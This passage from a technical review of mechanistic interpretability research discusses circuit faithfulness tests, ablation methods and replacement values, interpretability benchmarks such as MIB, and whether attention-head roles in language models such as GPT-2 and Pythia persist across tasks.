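| Induction | Small transformer | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Small transformer | Fails | Fails | Passes |
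| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the two circuits that a compiler had written into the weights passed every test. But a circuit can fail for fairly minor reasons. The equivalence test uses only the sign of the difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so a circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored 2 above it on half of the prompts and 2 below it on the rest would pass. A circuit can also fail the independence test because removing it leaves intact something unrelated to the task, such as a preference for common names. Passing is limited evidence too, because a test with too little data rarely rejects anything, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real deviation.

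The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the Mary and John circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

They also ran two tests that were more lenient, comparing each circuit with 100 random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Python circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Evidently, even a very large random circuit can lack an essential edge.

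For removal, the choice of reference distribution mattered more. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere, including the circuit, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage. In GPT-2 small, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with counterfactual ones, but not when they set them to zero. It fits the later finding that patching the 26 circuit heads does more damage than patching all 144 heads.

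### Matched random heads

A random circuit is a weak baseline if nearly all its components are irrelevant. A matched random control is fairer because it has the same number of heads in the same layers as the group under test. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applies such controls to a simple copying task in GPT-2 small. Each prompt contains four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth.

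Huang used 100 prompts to choose heads and 100 others to test them, measuring the log probability of the right word in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Setting each of the 144 heads to zero in turn gave almost the same ranking on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the test prompts, the five chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), a loss that reduces a probability by about a third.

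| Heads | Average effect on copying (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval) |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

None of 1,000 draws of either kind reached the effect of the chosen heads, so p = 0.001. This adds only limited evidence to the rank correlation, because if heads differ in importance and their order is stable, the top five will beat almost any other five. The control therefore rules out a lucky choice of heads, but the heads could still be important for text of any kind. The figures are also averages of single-head effects, so they don't measure the five heads' combined effect.

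To test specificity, Huang measured the same heads' effect on addition problems. Ablating a chosen head worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats, only 0.139 nats less than on copying. For random heads the average difference between the two tasks was 0.011 nats, and 7.8% of draws had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads did (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger rerun with 500 prompts, in which the chosen heads' difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the chosen heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001). The GPT-2 small results support the claim that these heads matter for copying, but not that they specialise in it. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where a head may well contribute to many tasks.

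Accuracy would have been a misleading measure of whether a head is specific to copying. GPT-2 small got 0% of the addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its score, and any head whose ablation damaged copying would have looked perfectly specific. On copying, accuracy was 99.5%, and ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Log probability avoids both problems, but addition is still a poor control task because the model could barely do it even before ablation, with an average log probability of −7.44 for the right answer. A task that the model performs about as well as copying would test specificity better.

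The study began with a programming error that Huang found in existing code. To remove one head, a program must set that head's output to zero before multiplying the joined outputs of the layer's heads by their shared matrix. The faulty code set values to zero after the multiplication, when each value already combined contributions from all the heads, so it removed an arbitrary slice of the layer's output. The effects it measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Because the faulty code runs without errors and produces a plausible ranking, Huang's code includes tests that the intervention changes only the intended head's output.

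### What the replacement value does

Even when an ablation is correctly placed, its result depends on the value that replaces the activation. Setting the activation to zero removes everything the component contributes, setting it to its mean removes only what varies between prompts, and setting it to a counterfactual value replaces one piece of information with another.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts all three on one scale. Let a and a′ be a component's values on the clean and counterfactual prompts, m their midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the component's value with v then corresponds to a dose of

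λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of its values on the two prompts, so the component no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 swaps the two values. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 for singular subjects and 7 for plural ones, then on a singular prompt these doses give activations of 5, 6 and 7.

| Replacement | Value | Dose, singular prompt | Dose, plural prompt |
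|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 7 or 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 6 | −6 |

Setting this neuron to zero gives every prompt a value well outside the neuron's normal range, far in the singular direction, so it does not remove the information about grammatical number. Using an average is safer but not always neutral for a particular pair of prompts, because the midpoint varies from pair to pair and a small Δ magnifies any gap between it and the average. For L9H6, one of GPT-2 small's name movers, mean ablation gave a median dose of about zero, but 40% of pairs had a dose outside the range from −1 to 1.

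*Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses this scale to explain self-repair. It defines a later unit's contribution, E, as the drop in the answer's margin when that unit takes its counterfactual value. As the dose to an earlier component changes, the contribution follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier component and γ is the strength of the coupling. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, for example, it contributes −1.0 in the intact model and 0.5 after mean ablation of the earlier component. It seems to have switched from harming the answer to supporting it, although it followed the same rule throughout. On this account, ablation releases an opposition that already existed. Doses outside the normal range can exaggerate the effect, but they are not its main cause.

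The evidence comes mainly from four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Because these doses lie between the fitted ones, the result shows that the response is smooth but doesn't prove that it is exactly linear.

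In GPT-2 small, the experiment varied the dose to two name movers. Of the ten known circuit heads in later layers, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next steepest, the backup L11H2. Much of the apparent repair could therefore come from L10H7 having less to oppose. However, even at a dose of zero, the name movers still output an average of their signals for the two names, so a backup that responds only when their output is missing altogether might stay inactive in this experiment. The paper acknowledges that a component that is dormant in the intact model and switches on after an ablation would not fit its account.

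Counterfactual replacement has the advantage of inserting a value that the component takes on some prompt, but the resulting combination of activations may be one that no prompt produces. For example, a patched name mover can copy "John" while the S-inhibition heads mark "John" as the name to avoid. Testing several kinds and strengths of replacement shows whether a conclusion depends on one unnatural state.

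### Does the activation carry the computation?

The claim that a head's activation carries a computation, such as "add these numbers", is stronger than the claim that the head is necessary. If the activation does carry the computation, moving it into a prompt that requires subtraction might make the model add instead. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

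To find strong candidates, Quirke first selected heads whose ablation damaged one kind of task much more than the others, then checked whether a probe could identify the task from their activity. Next, Quirke ablated a head and restored its clean activity at either the prompt positions or the answer positions. If restoring it at the prompt positions repairs the damage, the head has its effect before the model starts to answer, when one would expect it to help select a computation.

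In Qwen, ablating the five heads chosen for clock times reduced performance on that task by 1.875 nats and on any other by at most 0.486. Restoring the leading head at the prompt positions reversed 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% at the answer positions. Quirke then moved this head's activity from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 when the activity came from a prompt with the same operation as the target. The patch evidently carried something about the source prompt in general, not addition in particular. This head is in the first layer, where heads receive only the tokens and their positions, so it was perhaps never likely to carry a chosen operation.

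All eight prompt-side heads and head sets in Quirke's main comparison failed. Some patches had almost no effect, some moved the answer in the wrong direction, and others did no better than the controls. A patch can also succeed by carrying the answer itself, so another control used a source prompt with the same answer but a different computation.

Such failures mean little unless the method can detect a computation that is present. Quirke ran two positive controls:

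- In Qwen, adding a vector derived from worked examples raised success on comparisons from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector had no effect.
- Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract. One of the three models stored the operation compactly at one position. There, an intervention overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random vector of equal size.

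Neither control reproduces the main experiment, which patched attention heads in a large model against an explicit instruction. The rest of the model still has the original instruction, and several heads may carry it together. The results therefore show only that ablations, probes and repairs are not enough to infer that the heads carry a computation, though they may still carry one. The full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per kind of task.

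An extension to composed problems such as (a + b) × c gave a more precise negative result. A direction in Qwen's activations distinguished addition from subtraction very well, but adding it to the activations never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The 95% interval for the success rate has an upper limit of 10.9%, which rules out a large effect of this direction.

Some earlier attributions meet a comparable standard, such as the finding that patching the S-inhibition heads moves a position into another sentence. Transferring a variable, as here, is probably easier than transferring a whole operation.

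### Benchmarks with agreed answers

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so attributions cannot simply be checked against a known answer. The closest substitute is InterpBench, which takes a transformer compiled from a known program and trains a second one to perform the same computation with more natural weights. This procedure is hard to scale up. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied it to 30 new programs, only 8 of the resulting models passed the paper's check.

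*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines one such model with tests on ordinary ones. It covers the Mary and John task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It has two tracks, and the final scores come from prompts that entrants cannot see.

MIB's circuit track scores a ranking of edges by measuring faithfulness for the top 0.1% of edges, the top 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. If the circuits matched the model at every size, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If they had twice the model's effect at every size, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1. CPR therefore rewards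 circuits that omit harmful components and outperform the model. This is useful for finding components that help a behaviour, but such circuits do not describe the model faithfully. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that both scores give the range from 1% to 2% of components the same weight as the range from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking succeeds.

On the model with a known circuit, the score is the chance that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. The best of the original methods, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Random rankings scored 0.44, and exact patching of single edges scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly on some tasks because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer prompts, and because it tests each edge separately.

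The other track starts from a hypothesis about a variable and measures how often an interchange intervention gives the predicted answer. For 17 + 25, the variable might be the carried 1. Replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search did best overall among the original methods. In Llama-3.1, it scored 52% for the carry when averaged over layers and 66% in the best layer. For the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice science question, it scored 74% and 84%. The intervention tests whether part of the network behaves like the proposed variable. A low score could mean that the method failed or that the model doesn't use that variable.

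*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that received eight methods for circuits from three teams and two methods for variables from one team. Nikankin and colleagues' combination of a filter for unstable edges and an edge selection method did especially well on CMD. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, and many entries covered only a few of the combinations of model and task. The Mary and John task in GPT-2 small no longer separates the good methods, most of which had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

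On the variable track, the new methods raised the average score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%, and for its language from 63% to 72%, but did not improve the score for the carry. Both methods use nonlinear functions during training. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions can construct a variable that the model does not contain, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a more accurate attribution.

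Several methods have improved on the original scores since then:

- *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which changes how gradients pass through nonlinear steps. On five tasks in Llama-3.1, it had the best CMD three times and came second twice.
- The second-order correction by Zhang and Wang, in several steps, beat the two standard gradient methods on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. The exception was the Mary and John task in Gemma-2 2B.
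- *Matryoshka attribution* exceeded the runner-up by 46% to 343% for each combination of model and task, evidently on CPR, where higher scores are better.
- In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared those circuits with the ones from their own search, JuntaLearner. A single run with no tuning did better on CMD, necessity and specificity. They also found that the circuits from *Matryoshka attribution* for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small overshoot the model's performance considerably.

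The best method thus still depends on the measure. An average score can also hide which answers a circuit explains. Llama-3.1 gets 122 of the 586 public test questions wrong in MIB's harder science set. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separates correct answers from errors because a circuit that reproduces the model's correct answers may not reproduce its errors.

### From weaker to stronger checks

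The table orders the checks by how specific a claim they support, starting with the least specific.

| Check | What it rules out if the group passes | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The code changes only the intended components | A misplaced intervention | The group does nothing |
| Ablation has an effect on new prompts | A chance result on the prompts used for selection | Most groups would have a similar effect |
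| The effect exceeds that of matched random groups | An effect of size or layer alone | The group supports every task |
| Other tasks that the model can do remain intact | General damage | The effect comes from an unnatural activation |
| Counterfactual patches and several doses agree | An artefact of one replacement value | The group carries a different variable |
| Changing one variable gives the predicted answer, and changing others does not | The rival variables tested | The result holds only in similar prompts |
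| The activation has the predicted effect in a different context and beats matched controls | Transfer of the answer or of general context | Other groups can do the same |

A group can fail an early check and pass a later one. For instance, a backup head may have no effect when ablated alone but still carry the answer into another prompt. Faithfulness and completeness are not part of this order because they test whether a circuit leaves something out, and a circuit can be complete even if nobody knows what its groups do.

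The evidence in the first three rows is enough to claim that certain heads matter for copying. Calling them copying heads also requires evidence that the network can still perform comparable tasks without them. Claiming that they carry a word's position requires a patch that changes only that position.

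## Does a group keep its role when the task changes?

Some groups keep their role, but others have little effect in a second task, or even the opposite effect. This matters because researchers usually name a group after the one task in which they found it. If a group called "name movers" copies any kind of word, its name is too narrow, and removing the group to change one behaviour could damage many others. If a group does something different in another task, its name is misleading there.

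### Reuse between two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found extensive reuse in an early study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first used path patching to show that GPT-2 medium performs the Mary and John task with much the same circuit as GPT-2 small. They then gave GPT-2 medium descriptions such as "there is a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and asked for the colour of the pencil.

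Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word (here "pencil") and mover heads copy the answer to the output. The circuits differ between these two steps. In the Mary and John task, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name. In the colour task, three other heads collect information about the object in the question and steer the movers towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these three heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

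The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and patching them improved the answers slightly. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Changing only the inhibition heads gave better evidence. It reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average, as the account of the Mary and John task predicts. The inhibition heads can therefore influence the movers in both tasks, although this link is used effectively in only one.

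### Shared by two tasks or needed for all of them?

Two circuits may also overlap because they contain components that every task needs. Huang's specificity test compared copying with only one other task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

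For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the study selects the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit contains the components selected for at least half of the examples. Consistency is the share of an example's selected components that belong to this circuit. Specificity compares the damage from ablating different circuits:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating each of the other five circuits

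| Components | Method of estimating effects | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but most of the selected neurons changed from example to example. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more (average Jaccard index 0.56) than the circuits that the two methods found for the same task (0.23).

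The low specificity is probably due more to MLP layers than to heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits found with integrated gradients contained, on average per example, between 17 and all 28 of the model's MLP layers, depending on the task. Ablating that many MLP layers would probably ruin performance on any task, so the gap could be near zero even if the heads in each circuit were specialised.

All six circuits in this model shared 17 components (14 MLP layers and three heads). The head L4H10 is an attention sink. From the last position, it puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text and 10% on the body of the prompt. Heads often attend to this marker when they have little information to move. L15H18 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, mainly on the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the Mary and John task. A researcher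 who studied only one of these tasks might have called it a digit head or a name head. The third head, L9H21, divides its attention between the marker and the prompt. These descriptions come from attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, so they don't establish what the heads contribute to the answers.

The study weakens the case for a shared mechanism based on overlap alone, but it doesn't overturn Merullo and colleagues' findings. Their circuits contained only heads, and they point out that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads with the Mary and John circuit. Their intervention on the inhibition heads is also better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap. Ablating the 25 shared heads and testing the model on unrelated tasks would show how general those heads are.

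Other studies also find partial reuse:

- *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt. Searches with different relations between words selected different heads, but the selections repeatedly included a core that worked across relations.
- *Weight Patching* (2026) found little overlap between the highest-ranked heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks. Restoring the neurons found for one task usually helped that task most and helped the others somewhat.
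- *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by operation, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Leaving out attention sinks, the median head's main operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention.

### Writers and cancellers

A group that opposes the right answer in one task can support it in another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* tested three Pythia models on prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The hidden rule is that a pair is labelled A if its sum exceeds 7, so the model should continue with A. The paper used two families of rules, simple comparisons like this one and rules that depend on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

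Let R be the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A head's score is

d = average of (R_direct − R_corr) / (R_clean − R_corr)

R_clean is the value of R with the original examples, R_corr is its value with examples of a different rule, and R_direct is its value after an intervention on the head's direct route to the answer. A positive score means the head's direct contribution moves R towards its clean value. Heads with a statistically significant score of at least 0.05 are writers, and those with a significant score of −0.05 or below are cancellers.

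On new prompts, ablating the writers lowered R by 0.25 to 0.99 nats, and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.13 to 0.29. In Pythia-410M on the comparison rules, these effects were −0.25 and +0.29, and ablating both groups together changed R by 0.00, so testing only the combined group would have suggested that these heads don't matter.

Ablating the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the intact models chose the right one of two labels only 54.6% to 60.8% of the time, so some of the cancellers might belong to a poorly learned computation rather than a mechanism for holding back correct answers.

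The writers and the cancellers both kept their roles when the study tested them on the other family of rules. It then tested the groups from Pythia-410M on two word tasks, naming capitals and giving antonyms. Ablating the writers lowered the right answer's logit in both tasks. Ablating the cancellers raised it for capitals, by 0.14 or 0.23 depending on which family of rules was used to find them. For antonyms, ablating the cancellers found with the divisibility rules had almost no effect (+0.03), but ablating those found with the comparison rules lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so they were supporting the right answer on this task.

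The published lists contain three cancellers for the divisibility rules, and the same three plus L10H8, L13H1 and L19H15 for the comparison rules. The large effect on antonyms must therefore depend on these additional heads, alone or combined with the other three. L11H4 is the strongest canceller on both families of rules, but ablating it lowered the right answer's logit by only 0.069 on antonyms and had almost no effect on capitals.

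These numbers are weaker evidence for a change of role than they seem, because the study also changed its measure between tasks. For the rules, it compared the right label with the wrong one, but for words it measured only the right answer's logit. An ablation that lowered every logit equally would therefore look like a loss of support. Repeating the antonym test with a logit difference would settle whether the role changed.

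### The same facts under two instructions

Switching from number pairs to antonyms changes the text of the prompt as well as the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the information fixed and changed only the question. Each prompt states whether each of the connections A→B, B→C and A→C is present in a graph. The first question is whether A→B and B→C are both present, which makes a path from A to C. The second is whether the direct connection A→C is present. If the path exists but the direct connection doesn't, the right answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

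The study used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Falcon-H1 models. In each model, it examined three attention heads at increasing depth, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. It measured two quantities at the last token of the prompt.

Influence is how much a change at one site i affects a later site j. Each site has a task direction, calculated from the average difference between its activations under the two questions. Mohapatra and Bassett shift head i by two standard deviations (δ = 2) along its direction, once forwards and once backwards, and record the resulting positions z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ of site j along its own direction, also in standard deviations:

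I_ij = (z_j⁺ − z_j⁻) / 2δ

Importance is how much the right answer depends on a site. If m is the logit difference and m_i^replace is its value after mean ablation of site i, then

P_i = m − m_i^replace

A head can therefore influence later heads without being important for the answer. The table gives the average influence of H1 in the smaller Falcon model.

| Influence of H1 on | Question about the path | Question about the direct connection |
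|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

The influence on H3 more than doubled and the influence on H2 fell almost to zero, but all these influences are small. Shifting H1 by one standard deviation moved the other sites by less than 0.05. In the other four models, the largest changes involved H2.

Mohapatra and Bassett also measured how much the overall patterns changed between the two questions. They treated a model's six influence values as one vector and its four importance values as another, and calculated the angle each vector turned. The influence vector turned further than the importance vector in all four models they compared. The difference was 30° in Gemma but less than 1° in the larger Falcon model.

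This comparison is not very informative, because the residual stream accounts for at least 97.8% of the importance vector's squared length and so largely fixes its direction. In Gemma, the stream's importance fell from 8.04 to 3.31 logits between the questions, yet the importance vector turned by only 4°. When Mohapatra and Bassett left out the stream, the direction of influence changed more than that of importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. Influence can depend on the task, but these data don't show that it changes more than importance does.

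### Switching the task with an activation edit

Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task in Gemma and Qwen without changing the written question. They numbered the facts and asked "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. They calculated the average difference between the activations under the two questions, using separate prompts. They then added this difference to the activations before layer 12, from the number in the question to the end of the prompt, while the text still asked about Fact 1. They also ran the reverse edit.

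After the edit, each model answered the question that wasn't in the prompt on all 512 prompts where the two questions have different answers. On another 512 prompts, where the answers are the same, each model still answered correctly. Random edits of the same size changed no answers. The table gives the mean squared change in a head's output when one fact changes from absent to present, before and after the edit.

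| Model and head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The heads' influence on later sites also shifted toward the pattern for the other written question, with the squared distance between them falling by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

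It is less clear that the heads' role changed. A head that simply passes on the answer would respond to whichever fact the question is about. Mohapatra and Bassett chose the heads partly because their activity distinguishes true answers from false ones, so H2 and H3 may well do this. "Carries the answer" would then be a better label for them than "responds to Fact 1", because it fits under both questions. One could test this by swapping a head's output between prompts that ask about different facts but have the same answer. If the head carries only the answer, the swap should make no difference.

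Neither head alone accounts for much of the switch. The edit moved the logit difference by 18.0 in Gemma and 48.2 in Qwen. Restoring the original output of H2 or H3 while the edit stayed in place reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of this shift, so many other components must also carry the new answer.

### Predicting one head's response from another

If the task changes how H2 affects H3, knowing the task should help predict H3's response. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett shifted H2's output forwards and backwards along two directions, one for each fact. Let a_k be the resulting difference in H2's output for direction k, and b_k the difference in H3's output. They combined these into a response map:

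M = ½ Σ b_k a_kᵀ / ‖a_k‖², summed over the two directions

Multiplying the map M by any change in H2's output gives a predicted change in H3's output. Each prompt has two maps, one with the activation edit and one without it. The test replaced H2's output with its output on a prompt that differed in one fact. It then compared the actual change in H3's output with two predictions, one from the map for the current condition and one from the average of both maps.

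| Prediction | Mean squared error, Gemma | Mean squared error, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| H3 doesn't respond | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of both maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the map for the current condition instead of the average map reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. Both reductions are statistically reliable. Compared with predicting no response, the condition's own map removed 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. The maps miss most of what happens between these two heads in Qwen, so choosing the right one can't help much. The smaller reduction therefore doesn't mean that the task matters less in Qwen.

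The large error in Qwen may arise because H3 responds nonlinearly to H2, or because changing a fact moves H2's output in directions that the two shifts didn't cover. The factor of ½ can also make the predictions too small. If the two directions are perpendicular and the change follows only one of them, the map predicts half of a perfectly linear response. The error therefore doesn't show that H3's response is nonlinear.

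Even in Gemma, the test is fairly easy. The average includes the map for the wrong condition, and both maps are used to predict responses on the same prompt they were measured on. A harder test would use a map from one set of prompts to predict responses on another.

In a further experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett held the change in H2 fixed. They fine-tuned both models on graph tasks and asked whether two connections were both present. One was absent, so changing it could affect the answer only if the other was present. When the other was present, the same change in H2 produced a squared response in H3 that was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, which makes the response itself roughly a fifth to a quarter larger. In Gemma, the effect came from only one of the two connections and was slightly negative for the other, after subtracting the effect of random changes.

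### What should a role label include?

A role label should specify the task, the kind of prompts and the model. The antonym results show why the task matters, since "canceller" may be the wrong name for the same group on that task.

A circuit can stop matching the model when the prompts change, even if the task stays the same. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added sentences such as "Mary was happy" to the Mary and John prompts, so that both names occurred twice. A new search in GPT-2 small selected every head of the original circuit again, but the original circuit's logit difference was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full model. With a third "Mary", the circuit's logit difference rose to 3.17 and the full model's fell to 1.23.

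The circuit outperformed the model because Nainani and colleagues tested it with everything outside the circuit ablated. This removed the route by which the second "Mary" reaches the heads that detect repetition, so these heads flagged only "John" as repeated. In the intact model, the S-inhibition head L8H6 divides its attention between the two repeated names. The label "steers the name movers away from the repeated name" is therefore accurate only when a prompt repeats just one name.

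A task can also use many of the same heads in a new setting even when the signals they carry change. Franco and colleagues compared the Mary and John task in four languages and found that it used many of the same components in each, but that the signals between them were often specific to one language.

Similar heads can have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found one active negative mover, which helps the model because it attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead. It had the largest effect of any head in their path patching. Other roles stay the same when the model changes. For example, the groups in the box-tracking circuit carried the same kinds of information after fine-tuning.

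It also helps to describe what a head does separately from its effect on the answer. "Lowers the logit of the word it attends to" fits the negative movers in both GPT-2 models, whereas "opposes the right answer" fits only those in the smaller model. "L11H4 is a canceller" is too broad. A more accurate label would be "in Pythia-410M, on prompts with four labelled number pairs, L11H4 directly lowers the right label's score relative to the wrong one".
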